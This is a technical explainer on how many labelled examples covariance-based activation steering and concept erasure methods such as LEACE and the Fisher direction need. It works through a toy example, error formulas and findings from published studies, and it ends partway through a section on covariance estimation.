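# How many examples covariance-based steering and concept erasure need, and what estimation error does

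## What do covariance-based erasure and steering compute from examples?

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector of d numbers, called an activation, which later layers use in their computations. In current models, d is usually several thousand. Many concepts, such as whether a statement is true or whether a passage is toxic, shift activations consistently enough that simple arithmetic can detect the shift. Two kinds of intervention use this. Activation steering pushes activations toward a concept while the model writes, which changes the output without retraining. Concept erasure edits activations so that a classifier can no longer detect the concept in them. Interpretability researchers use erasure to test whether a model relies on a concept, and others use it to keep a system from using information such as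 a person's gender.

Concept erasure and steering both have closed-form versions. A user records activations on examples with and without the concept, then computes the edit from their means and covariances using a formula, without a training loop. For several of these formulas, there is a proof that no other edit of the same kind achieves the same goal while changing the activations less. The proofs assume the true means and covariances, but the user has only estimates, often from a few hundred examples in a space of several thousand dimensions. Some of these quantities are far harder to estimate than others, so the accuracy of an edit depends heavily on which ones the method uses.

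### Means and covariances on eight examples

The data are n activations, each with a label for whether the concept is present. Real activations are too long to work through by hand, so take an invented case with d = 2 and n = 8:

- with the concept: (8, 2), (4, 0), (6, 2), (6, 0)
- without it: (4, 2), (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, 0)

The class means are (6, 1) and (2, 1), and the overall mean μ is (4, 1). The mean difference δ is the first class mean minus the second, which is (4, 0). On average, the concept shifts the first coordinate by 4 and doesn't change the second.

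The within-class covariance Σ describes how activations vary among examples that share a label. Subtract each example's own class mean, and in both classes the same four remainders are left: (2, 1), (−2, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first coordinate of these has an average square of 2, the second an average square of 1, and their product averages 1. So

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]],

written row by row. (The usual estimator divides by slightly less than the number of examples. That rescales Σ and has no effect on any direction below.) The off-diagonal 1 will matter: whatever the label, examples with a high second coordinate tend to have a high first coordinate too.

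The formulas also use two quantities related to Σ. The total covariance, written S below, measures variation around the overall mean and ignores the labels. It equals Σ plus p(1−p)δδᵀ, where p is the share of examples with the concept, and in this example it is [[6, 1], [1, 1]]. The cross-covariance measures how each coordinate varies with the label, coded 1 or 0. Here it is (1, 0), which is δ divided by 4. The research group EleutherAI proves in a blog post on erasure that, for a concept with two values, the cross-covariance always equals δ times the variance of the label, p(1−p), so it adds no information beyond δ.

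### Pushing along δ, reading along Σ⁻¹δ

Difference-in-means steering adds a multiple of the mean difference to the activation:

x → x + aδ.

With a = 1, the average example without the concept, (2, 1), lands on (6, 1), the average example with it. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) estimates δ by averaging the difference in activations across contrast pairs, typically the same question followed by two different answers. Two theoretical results support this choice, and neither involves a covariance. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) shows that the mean difference is the fixed vector that brings negative examples closest to their positive partners in mean squared distance. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same vector without pairs. It shows that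 among affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) that alter only one class and bring its mean onto the other's, the smallest change is a shift by the mean difference.

Suppose we instead want to detect the concept, and we score each of the eight examples by how far it lies along δ, which here is its first coordinate. The examples with the concept score 8, 4, 6 and 6, and the others score 4, 0, 2 and 2. One example from each group scores 4, so no threshold classifies every example correctly.

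The Fisher direction, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, corrects the mean difference by the covariance:

w = Σ⁻¹δ.

The inverse of Σ is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], so w = (4, −4). Divided by 4, the score is now the first coordinate minus the second. It equals 6, 4, 4 and 6 for the examples with the concept, and 2, 0, 0 and 2 for those without. Any threshold between 2 and 4 separates the classes. The second coordinate helps even though its average is the same in both classes, because it shares noise with the first coordinate and subtracting it cancels some of that noise.

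The discriminability D is the distance between the class means in units of within-class spread, D² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. In the example D² = 16, so the means lie four standard deviations apart along w, but only 4/√2, or about 2.8, standard deviations apart along δ.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true from false statements. They call the mean difference a "mass-mean" probe and use the Σ⁻¹ version when the test data resemble the training data. Their motivating case is close to the toy one. A second feature, unrelated to truth, lies at an oblique angle to the truth direction and interferes with it. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) explains, in describing its baseline, that multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary strongly for reasons unrelated to the label. *High-Dimensional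 Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that the mean difference and the Σ⁻¹ version point in the same direction if activations vary equally in all directions within a class. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score separates them better than wᵀx, a standard result that Sadeghi and Becker (2026) restate for their own probes in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*

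### What it takes to hide a concept from linear predictors

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines successful erasure as linear guardedness. Activations x are linearly guarded if no linear predictor of the concept, b + vᵀx, achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every choice of b and v and for every convex loss function, such as squared error or cross-entropy.

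They prove that this is equivalent to the class means being equal, which is easier to check. It is also equivalent to zero cross-covariance, because the cross-covariance is a multiple of δ.

For a convex loss, the average loss over the examples of one class is never lower than the loss at that class's average prediction. For a linear predictor, this average prediction is the prediction at the class mean. If the class means coincide, both classes therefore have the same average prediction, and always predicting that constant does at least as well. If the means differ, a linear predictor can beat every constant under cross-entropy loss, because tilting the best constant predictor slightly along δ lowers the loss.

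The definition still allows nonlinear classifiers to succeed, since two classes can have the same mean but differently shaped distributions. It also allows a linear classifier to be accurate, because it covers only convex losses and accuracy isn't one. Suppose one class has the value −1 nine times in ten and +9 otherwise, and another has +1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Both means are 0, so the values are linearly guarded, yet a linear classifier that checks only the sign identifies the class 90% of the time. Activations are rarely that skewed, but "no linear classifier can detect the concept" is a slight overstatement of what equal means guarantee.

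### LEACE, with one direction to read and another to remove

Many edits equalise the class means. Setting every activation to zero is one of them. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine edit that does it with the smallest mean squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the total covariance S, and W⁺ undoes it. P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of W times the cross-covariance. The map subtracts the mean, rescales so that the activations have equal variance in every direction, picks out the part that correlates with the concept, undoes the rescaling, and subtracts the result from x. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same map is optimal for every squared distance that comes from an inner product, so the user doesn't have to choose one.

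For a concept with two values the formula shrinks a great deal. The cross-covariance is a multiple of δ, so P projects onto the single vector Wδ:

P = (Wδ)(Wδ)ᵀ / (δᵀWWδ).

Since WW = S⁻¹, the product W⁺PW becomes δ(S⁻¹δ)ᵀ / (δᵀS⁻¹δ). What remains is to exchange the total covariance for the within-class one. An identity in Sadeghi and Becker does it: Sw = (1 + p(1−p)D²)δ when w = Σ⁻¹δ. So S⁻¹δ is just w divided by a number. In the example the number is 1 + 16/4 = 5, and S⁻¹δ is indeed (0.8, −0.8), a fifth of (4, −4). The number appears above and below the fraction line and cancels, which leaves

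r(x) = x − δ · wᵀ(x − μ) / (wᵀδ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ.

In this form the eraser is easy to follow. It measures how much of the concept an activation holds along w, the reading direction, and then subtracts that amount along δ, the removed direction. The two generally point different ways. (With more than two classes the eraser removes a subspace. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, an older language model, it takes out 17 dimensions.)

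For the eight examples, wᵀδ = 16 and wᵀ(x − μ) = 4(x₁ − x₂ − 3), where x₁ and x₂ are the first and second coordinates of x. The table shows the fraction of δ that LEACE subtracts from each example and where the example ends up. The last column is for orthogonal projection, a simpler eraser discussed below.

| Example | Concept | Fraction of δ subtracted | After LEACE | After orthogonal projection |
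|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | yes | 3/4 | (5, 2) | (4, 2) |
| (4, 0) | yes | 1/4 | (3, 0) | (4, 0) |
| (6, 2) | yes | 1/4 | (5, 2) | (4, 2) |
| (6, 0) | yes | 3/4 | (3, 0) | (4, 0) |
| (4, 2) | no | −1/4 | (5, 2) | (4, 2) |
| (0, 0) | no | −3/4 | (3, 0) | (4, 0) |
| (2, 2) | no | −3/4 | (5, 2) | (4, 2) |
| (2, 0) | no | −1/4 | (3, 0) | (4, 0) |

Both classes now have the mean (4, 1), so the erasure is complete. In this tiny example the classes also coincide point for point, which is unlikely with real activations. LEACE has in effect discarded the first coordinate and reconstructed what it could of it from the second, so the two remain correlated. Strictly, the guarantee holds only for the sample used to compute the means and covariances.

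If w in the formula is replaced by any other vector v with vᵀδ ≠ 0, the new difference between the class means is δ − δ·(vᵀδ)/(vᵀδ), which is still zero. So as long as the removed direction is the true δ, any such reading direction erases the concept, and the covariance only determines how large the edit has to be. With an estimated δ̂, the cancellation is no longer exact, and the choice of reading direction also affects erasure.

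### The neighbouring methods

The most obvious choice of v is δ itself. The eraser then reads and removes along the same direction, which makes it an orthogonal projection that deletes an activation's component along the mean difference. Many people who use steering to suppress a behaviour do this. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove that this method is a special case of LEACE. If activations have mean zero and identity covariance, and the steering vector has length one, the two edits are identical. The algebra requires only that Σ⁻¹δ point along δ, so the edits also match under any other covariance Σ that has δ as an eigenvector, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning.

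Real activations meet neither condition exactly, and the toy example shows how much larger the edits become as a result. Orthogonal projection around the mean also equalises the class means, but its average squared edit is 6, against 5 for LEACE. The usual recipe doesn't subtract the mean first, so it would send every first coordinate to 0 instead of 4, and its average squared edit is 22. Most of that comes from moving the whole cloud of points, which does nothing for erasure.

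Belrose and colleagues measured a difference of this kind in real models. They erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B and recorded the model's prediction loss in bits per byte of text. The loss was 0.69 both for the unmodified model and after erasing random subspaces of the same size. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with a version of orthogonal projection. They attributed the gap between the two methods to collateral damage to other features. The covariance probably explains much of the gap, but the orthogonal version also lacked the centring term, so the comparison doesn't isolate the covariance. LEACE can also lengthen some activations, because it reads in one direction and removes in another. At certain layers of some models, activations grew until the output failed. Blending LEACE with the orthogonal projection fixed this and still equalised the class means,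 as any weighted average of two erasers for the same δ does.

If the labels are available at the moment of editing, the edit does not require the covariance. EleutherAI derives the smallest possible edit for this case. With balanced classes, this edit shifts examples with the concept by −δ/2 and the others by +δ/2, and the average squared edit is 4 in the example. Because the edit depends on the label, it can leave traces that a nonlinear model can detect. EleutherAI advises against training a deep network on activations edited this way.

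Covariance-matching steering goes the opposite way and uses more of the covariance. Equal means leave any difference in spread between the classes untouched, so Singh and colleagues also require the covariances to agree. Their map acts only on examples of the source class, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, and gives them the mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁ of the target class:

x → μ₁ + A(x − μ₀), with A = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2).

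In one dimension, if the source class has standard deviation 1 and the target class has standard deviation 3, A is 3, and the map triples each example's distance from its class mean before moving it to the target class. If the two covariances are equal, as in the eight examples, A is the identity and the method reduces to adding δ. When both classes are Gaussian, the formula maps one distribution onto the other while moving points the smallest average squared distance. It assumes that both covariance matrices have full rank, and each matrix has to be estimated from the examples of a single class.

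Another method, principal-component steering, takes the difference within each contrast pair and steers along the direction in which those differences vary most, the top eigenvector of their covariance. Im and Li point out that if every pair differs by exactly the same vector, the differences don't vary and the direction is undefined. This happens in the toy data when the examples that share a remainder are paired, because every difference is then (4, 0).

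### The quantities to estimate, and how much data people use

| Method | What it does | What it must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means steering | adds aδ | δ |
| Orthogonal projection | removes the component along δ | δ, plus μ if centred |
| Fisher direction | scores activations by wᵀx | δ and Σ⁻¹, in the product Σ⁻¹δ |
| LEACE | reads along Σ⁻¹δ, removes along δ | μ, δ and Σ⁻¹ (or S⁻¹) |
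| Principal-component steering | adds a multiple of the top eigenvector | an eigenvector of the covariance of pair differences |
| Covariance-matching steering | maps one class onto the other | two class means and two covariances, with an inverse square root of one |

A covariance matrix has far more entries than a mean difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model with d = 4,096, the mean difference has 4,096 entries. The covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has d(d+1)/2 distinct entries, or about 8.4 million. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* reports 2.4 to 4.7 million distinct entries for the models it studies.

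Sample sizes haven't grown to match, at least where people have to collect labelled examples. Rimsky and colleagues average over "hundreds of diverse contrast pairs" to reduce noise. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that 300 to 500 pairs worked about as well as 1,000 on a 9-billion-parameter model, though its method uses the pairs to choose which parts of an activation to steer. Marks and Tegmark's datasets range from 354 to 31,960 statements. One of their training sets, made up of comparisons between numbers, has 1,980 statements, and they fit on 80% of them. In LLaMA-2-13B, where d = 5,120, the aspect ratio γ = d/n is then about 3.2.

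Some studies use much larger samples, mostly where nobody has to label examples by hand. Belrose and colleagues fitted their part-of-speech erasers on 2²², or about 4.2 million, tokens that software had tagged automatically. Tokens from the same document resemble one another, so the number of independent examples was smaller, but it still far exceeded d. Gaintseva and colleagues estimated the cross-covariances from 1,000 examples and the total covariance, which needs no labels, from 50,000 activations on broad prompts unrelated to the concept. This is a sensible way to limit labelling. The broad prompts describe a different population from the labelled examples, but the formula then minimises the edit on broad text, which is arguably where a small edit matters most.

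Sadeghi and Becker's experiment is closer to the usual case. For sentiment, they had 2,000 restaurant and shop reviews and held back half for evaluation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the other 1,000 reviews produce about 4.1 million activation values, but the covariance matrix estimated from them has twice as many distinct entries. The estimated matrix is singular (it has no inverse), so they add a multiple of the identity before inverting it.

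## How many examples does a mean difference need?

The mean difference δ is the easiest of these quantities to estimate. A few hundred examples are usually enough to estimate its direction well, even in a space of several thousand dimensions, because the error depends on the total variance of the activations rather than the number of dimensions.

Suppose a user draws n₁ independent examples with the concept and n₀ without it, and both classes have the covariance Σ. Averaging n₁ examples divides the variance of each coordinate by n₁, and subtracting one independent average from another adds their variances. Summed over all coordinates, the expected squared distance between the estimate and the truth is

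E‖δ̂ − δ‖² = tr(Σ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀).

The trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. For n examples split evenly between the classes, the error is 4 tr(Σ)/n. When the classes are uneven, the size of the smaller one limits accuracy. An estimate from 50 examples with the concept and any number without it is no more accurate than one from 100 of each.

With n contrast pairs, δ̂ is the average of n differences, and

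E‖δ̂ − δ‖² = tr(Σ_Δ)/n,

where Σ_Δ is the covariance of the pair differences. The arithmetic of pairing changes nothing here. As both Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, point out, averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting the class averages. What helps is collecting matched examples. If two activations come from the same question with different answers, whatever the question contributes to both of them cancels. If the partners vary independently, Σ_Δ equals 2Σ and the two formulas agree.

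If we draw four new examples per class at random from a population with the same means and covariance as the eight toy examples, the expected squared error of the mean difference is 3 × (1/4 + 1/4) = 1.5, while the squared length of δ is 16. The matched pairs described earlier all have the same difference, so Σ_Δ is zero and one pair is enough to estimate δ.

### From squared error to an angle

Users can rescale a steering vector, so its direction usually matters more than its length. To get from the squared error to an angle, compare the noise in a single pair with the signal:

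ρ = tr(Σ_Δ)/‖δ‖².

For n unpaired examples of each class, the same ratio applies with 2tr(Σ) in the numerator.

Write the estimate as δ̂ = δ + e. In a high-dimensional space the error e usually spreads over many directions, so it is nearly perpendicular to δ, and its squared length is close to the expected value, tr(Σ_Δ)/n. By Pythagoras, ‖δ̂‖² is then about ‖δ‖²(1 + ρ/n). The cosine of the angle between estimate and truth is the ratio of the two lengths:

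cos(δ̂, δ) ≈ 1/√(1 + ρ/n).

Solving for n gives ρc²/(1 − c²) as the number of pairs needed to reach a target cosine c. The table lists this number for three values of ρ that are plausible for language models, for reasons given below. All the entries are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| Target cosine | Angle | Pairs needed | ρ = 3 | ρ = 15 | ρ = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 26° | 4.3ρ | 13 | 64 | 102 |
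| 0.95 | 18° | 9.3ρ | 28 | 139 | 222 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 49ρ | 148 | 739 | 1,182 |

Going from 0.95 to 0.99 takes about five times as many pairs.

The rule is an approximation, and it underestimates the cosine in the toy example. With four examples per class it predicts 0.96, but the typical value is about 0.98, because two thirds of the variance lies along δ, and error along δ changes the length of the estimate but not its direction. In thousands of dimensions that share is normally small. A more realistic problem is that a few directions may hold most of the variance. The squared length of e then varies a lot from sample to sample, so a single estimate can be clearly better or worse than the rule predicts.

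By the same algebra, small samples produce vectors that are too long, by a factor of about √(1 + ρ/n). With ρ = 24 and 20 pairs, the estimate is nearly 50% longer than δ. This fits what Bas and Novak (2025) report in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, where the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrinks as they add examples. The extra length is all perpendicular to δ, so adding δ̂ at full strength still moves an activation about the right distance along δ, but also moves it in directions unrelated to the concept. If the user first rescales δ̂ to the length of δ, the push along δ in this example falls to 67% of what it should be.

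### Why the number of dimensions hardly matters

These formulas do not include the dimension d. A coordinate adds to the error only through its variance, so one that barely varies adds almost nothing, and a larger d does not by itself require more pairs. For example, if a model stored every coordinate twice, d would double, but so would both tr(Σ_Δ) and ‖δ‖², so ρ and the number of pairs needed would stay the same.

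Dimension matters if every direction varies equally. With Σ equal to the identity matrix, tr(Σ) is d, so n must grow in proportion to d to keep the error below a fixed size. Statistical results often assume this case. Anderson and colleagues, for example, note that estimators designed to resist corrupted data need n well above d when the data are Gaussian-like, which is hard to satisfy with d = 4,096. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the length of δ also matters. The aspect ratio γ = d/n is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a mean difference, and a steering vector fitted on 200 pairs in 4,096 dimensions can be quite accurate.

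The remaining error is largest in directions where the pair differences vary most, because its variance along a unit vector u is uᵀΣ_Δu/n. In the toy example with unpaired draws, the top eigenvector of Σ points along (0.85, 0.53) and accounts for 87% of the total variance, so it accounts for the same share of the expected squared error. In a language model, a poorly estimated vector therefore mixes δ with whatever else varied strongly in the sample, which may well be something the model uses. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) similarly warn in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* that when contrastive data is limited, other features that occur alongside the concept can contaminate the recovered direction.

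With balanced unpaired classes, the error in the mean difference along any direction has a standard deviation of 2/√n times the within-class standard deviation in that direction, so the relative error is the same in every direction. For methods that rescale activations to equal variance, as LEACE and the Fisher direction do, the total squared error therefore grows with the dimension. The expected value of (δ̂ − δ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(δ̂ − δ) is 4d/n, or 4γ, however the variance is distributed. With d = 4,096 and n = 1,000 this is about 16, as large as D² for two classes four standard deviations apart. This calculation assumes that the user knows Σ exactly.

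### How large ρ is in practice

Braun tested how many examples a stable steering vector needs, using layer 13 activations (d = 4,096) from Llama 2-7B-Chat. The data were 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, such as whether it would take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 of these pairs, 25 times for each size, and compared each subset's vector with the reference. For most behaviours, the cosine between the two exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 samples are enough for a stable vector in most cases and used 250 by default.

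These cosines are somewhat flattering. The reference has an error of its own, and a subset of 150 pairs makes up 30% of the reference, so the two vectors share part of their error. The overlap is easy to correct for. The gap between the average of m pairs and the average of all 500 has an expected squared length of tr(Σ_Δ)(1/m − 1/500), and it is uncorrelated with the full average. The expected cosine between the two is therefore about

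√((1 + ρ/500)/(1 + ρ/m)).

Setting this to 0.95 at m = 150 gives ρ ≈ 24. Treating the measured cosine as the cosine with the true δ would have given 16. With ρ = 24, a 150-pair vector has a cosine of about 0.93 with the true δ, an angle of 22°, and the 500-pair reference has a cosine of about 0.98. Most behaviours had measured cosines above 0.95, so 24 is closer to an upper limit for them than to a typical value.

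A second measurement in the same thesis supports this range. Braun plotted the lengths of individual pair differences relative to the length of the steering vector. The ratio was near 2 for the behaviours that responded best to steering and above 4 for those that responded least. The average squared length of a pair difference is ‖δ‖² + tr(Σ_Δ), so dividing it by ‖δ‖² gives 1 + ρ. The ratios therefore imply ρ ≈ 3 for the first group and ρ above 15 for the second. By the cosine rule, the first group needs about 28 pairs for a cosine of 0.95 and the second at least 139. The convergence curves also settle sooner for the more steerable behaviours.

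These values come from one layer of one model, with short multiple-choice prompts and activations recorded at the answer letter. Free-form text may well be noisier. Current sample sizes look adequate if ρ is similar elsewhere. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use 300 examples per behaviour for multiple-choice questions and 128 pairs for open-ended answers. At ρ = 24, these would give cosines of about 0.96 and 0.92.

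Everything so far assumes independent examples, but many datasets contain fewer independent examples than their size suggests. Bas and Novak build 200 examples per behaviour by combining ten prompts, five on each side, with 20 questions. Adding more questions would not reduce the noise from the wording of the prompts, which is averaged over only five prompts per side. Counting such a set as 100 independent pairs would make the vector look more reliable than it is.

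If a share ε of the pairs is mislabelled, with the two answers swapped, the average difference shrinks to (1 − 2ε)δ but keeps its direction. With 20% swapped, the vector is 60% as long. The noise doesn't shrink with it, so reaching the same cosine takes nearly three times as many pairs. Anderson and colleagues found this pattern when they deliberately swapped labels in training sets of 800 pairs. The vector got shorter but its cosine with the clean vector hardly changed, so retuning the steering strength would repair most of the damage. Pairs that consistently express some other behaviour are worse, because they change the direction of the average, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't correct it.

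A more sophisticated estimator doesn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed. Robust estimators give less weight to outliers, which helps if some of the data are bad. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson, 2025) finds that with few examples in many dimensions, the best robust estimators typically do about as well on corrupted data as the plain average does on the uncorrupted part. On clean steering data, the most effective one that Anderson and colleagues tried made almost no difference.

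### Stable vectors and unstable scores

The most detailed theory of this kind of variability concerns concept activation vectors, which researchers mostly use to explain image classifiers. A concept activation vector is a direction that separates examples of a concept, such as striped patterns, from randomly chosen examples. Researchers can compute it as a difference of means or by training a linear classifier. The TCAV score is the share of images of a class, such as zebras, for which moving the activation slightly along the vector would raise the model's output for that class. Because the random examples differ from run to run, the same model and concept can give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

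In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) show that the variance of a concept activation vector falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. For the difference of means, the total variance is exactly tr(Σ_z)/N, where Σ_z is the covariance of the random examples. For logistic regression and for the hinge loss used in support vector machines, they prove the same rate in the limit of large N, under further assumptions. They tested the prediction on images, tables, text and image–text models, computing 50 vectors at each of several values of N between 10 and 300 and repeating the procedure ten times. The variance fell roughly as predicted in all of these tests.

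The difference of means followed the prediction most closely. At one layer of BERT, the curve fitted to its variance was 2.4/N, with almost no constant term. For logistic regression at the same layer, the fit was 4.0/N plus a constant of 0.12, which makes up about 90% of the fitted variance at N = 300. The theorem implies that this constant should eventually disappear, but it hadn't at the sample sizes tested.

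This result covers only the error from the random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau hold the concept examples fixed, because labelled examples are scarce (a common image dataset has about 50 per concept) and random ones are easy to get. This leaves out the 1/n₁ term in the formula at the start of this section. Someone who reruns the method with the same 50 concept examples and thousands of fresh random ones will get nearly identical vectors, but they will all share the error from those 50 concept examples. In separate experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau find that using more concept examples makes the vectors more stable, as the formula predicts.

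The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, fell at first and then levelled off in many of their settings, even though the vector kept improving. This happens because the score thresholds each image's effect at zero. Let s be the true effect on one image of moving along the vector, and suppose that the estimate of s has a standard deviation of 1/√N. An image with s = 0.1 gets the right sign 84% of the time at N = 100 and 98% of the time at N = 400. An image with s = 0.01 gets the right sign only 58% of the time at N = 400 and needs N = 40,000 to reach 98%. An image with s exactly 0 counts as positive half the time at any N. These errors don't cancel across images, because every image is scored with the same estimated vector and borderline images tend to flip together.

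The variance of the score never vanishes only if some images have an effect of exactly zero. If their effects are merely close to zero, the variance does vanish as the number of examples grows, though possibly only at sample sizes that nobody collects. The remaining variance also depends on the estimator. At another BERT layer, the fitted variance of the score levelled off at 0.023 with logistic regression (a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1) and at practically zero with the difference of means.

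With a fixed number of random examples, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using all of them at once to get a stable vector, for instance for steering. To get a stable score, they recommend splitting the examples into several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. However, each run then uses a noisier vector, which moves every image's contribution toward one half. At N = 100, the image that should always count as positive does so only 84% of the time, and averaging more runs of that size estimates this percentage more precisely without bringing it closer to 100%.

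Steering evaluations use thresholds too. Anderson and colleagues measured success both as the average change in the model's preference between two answers and as the percentage of questions on which it picked the intended one. The percentage was noisier, which they attributed to its being discrete.

### When an accurate vector steers badly

More examples bring δ̂ closer to δ, but adding δ itself may not change the model's behaviour as intended. Braun's thesis has the clearest evidence of this. It compares seven ways of writing the training prompts. The usual format appends the answer letter to each question. Another omits the answer and puts an instruction before the question that tells the model to show or avoid the behaviour. Vectors from the instruction format converged very fast. For most behaviours, ten pairs already gave a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair reference, which implies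 a ρ of about 1.

No format clearly steered better than the others on average, and under every format between 29% and 43% of the test questions moved in the wrong direction. For individual behaviours, this share ranged from 3% to 50%. All tests used the answer-letter format, which may have favoured vectors trained on it. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats also pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling error can't explain such wide gaps between vectors this stable. Each format's vectors converge to a different true mean difference. The instruction format probably converges quickly because every positive example contains nearly the same added words, so part of what the differences have in common is how the model represents the instruction.

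Vectors fitted on the same amount of data also work much better for some behaviours than for others. Using 300 examples per behaviour, Hundia and colleagues raised the share of intended answers in Gemma-2-9B from 24% to 98% for a preference for immediate rewards, but only from 68% to 84% for a self-preservation instinct. The choice of layer also mattered. For hallucination, steering at the layer where the two classes were best separated along the steering direction reached 72%, while steering at the best layer reached 96%. They tested on 50 questions per behaviour, so differences of a few points mean little, but these are much larger.

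Estimation error might still explain part of the variation between behaviours, and a result by Bhattarai and Alhanai appears to support this. They compute a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing ‖δ̂‖² by the summed variances of the two classes, which is essentially 1/ρ for unpaired examples. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the model responded to steering. In synthetic data with a known feature direction, its rank correlation with the cosine between the estimated and true directions was 0.91. They suggest that steering works to the extent that the vector recovers the true direction.

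The synthetic result is roughly what the cosine rule predicts, since at a fixed n a lower ρ means a higher cosine. This explanation doesn't carry over easily to the real models, because most of the 38 datasets come from the collection that Braun used, where a few hundred pairs already bring the cosine above 0.95 for most behaviours. Errors that small are unlikely to explain why some behaviours respond well to steering and others hardly respond. A more likely explanation is that ρ also measures how much the examples differ from one another. When ρ is high, the shift from one answer to the other varies a lot between questions, so adding one fixed vector suits only some of them. Braun similarly takes the evidence as a sign that no single direction represents these behaviours well. Both studies are correlational, so neither settles the question.

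Steering also tolerates a moderate error in direction. Anderson and colleagues turned steering vectors away from their original direction by putting outliers in the training activations. Performance fell as the angle grew, with large differences between runs, but vectors within a fairly wide angle of the original still worked, and in some cases a turned vector did better than the original. They also repeated some of their corruption experiments with about 8,000 training pairs instead of 800, and the results were much the same except that they varied less between runs. The fivefold increase in data that raises the cosine from 0.95 to 0.99 therefore probably improves steering little. Erasure tolerates less error. Orthogonal projection along an estimate with a cosine of 0.95 leaves a mean difference 31% as long as the original, because the sine of 18° is 0.31, and even at 0.99 it leaves 14%.

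## What goes wrong when a covariance matrix is estimated from too few examples?

The inverse covariance matrix that LEACE and the Fisher direction use is much harder to estimate than the mean difference, because the number of examples it needs depends on the number of dimensions, d. With fewer than d examples, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, and even with two or three times d, the inverse is a poor estimate.

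A covariance matrix Σ̂ estimated from n activations of dimension d, after subtracting two class means, is singular until n reaches d + 2. Each example adds at most one new direction in which the sample varies, and subtracting the two means removes two, so Σ̂ has rank at most n − 2. For instance, two points in a plane lie on a line, so a covariance matrix computed from them has no variance perpendicular to that line. For d = 4,096, about 2,049 activations contain as many numbers as the covariance matrix has distinct entries, but about half of the eigenvalues of Σ̂ are still exactly zero.

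The zero variances come from the sample, since the population does vary in those directions. Inverting the matrix would treat those directions as infinitely informative. Sadeghi and Becker, who had fewer examples than dimensions, add a multiple of the identity to Σ̂ and derive that, as this multiple shrinks to zero, the Fisher direction becomes the part of δ̂ orthogonal to all the within-class variation in the sample. Along this direction, all training examples with the concept have one score and all those without it have a different one. The classes look perfectly separated, but they would look just as separated if the labels were random.

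### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Above d + 2 examples the matrix is invertible but can still be very inaccurate. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how inaccurate, in the limit where d and n are both large. Suppose the true covariance is the identity matrix, so that every true eigenvalue is 1. The sample eigenvalues λ then spread over the interval between

λ₋ = (1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = (1 + √γ)²,

with density √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγλ). If γ is above 1, a share 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, and the density covers the rest. Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, derives the law and notes that estimating the mean costs one example, so n − 1 replaces n. With two class means it is n − 2, a negligible change at most of the sample sizes below.

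The table applies the law to d = 4,096. Its last two columns describe the inverse, which comes next.

| n | γ | Sample eigenvalues (true value 1) | Average of 1/λ (true value 1) | Correlation of estimated with true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 3,096 zeros, the rest from 1.05 to 9.14 | no inverse | none |
| 4,500 | 0.91 | 0.002 to 3.82 | 11.1 | 0.30 |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.086 to 2.91 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
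| 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| 409,600 | 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 1.01 | 0.995 |

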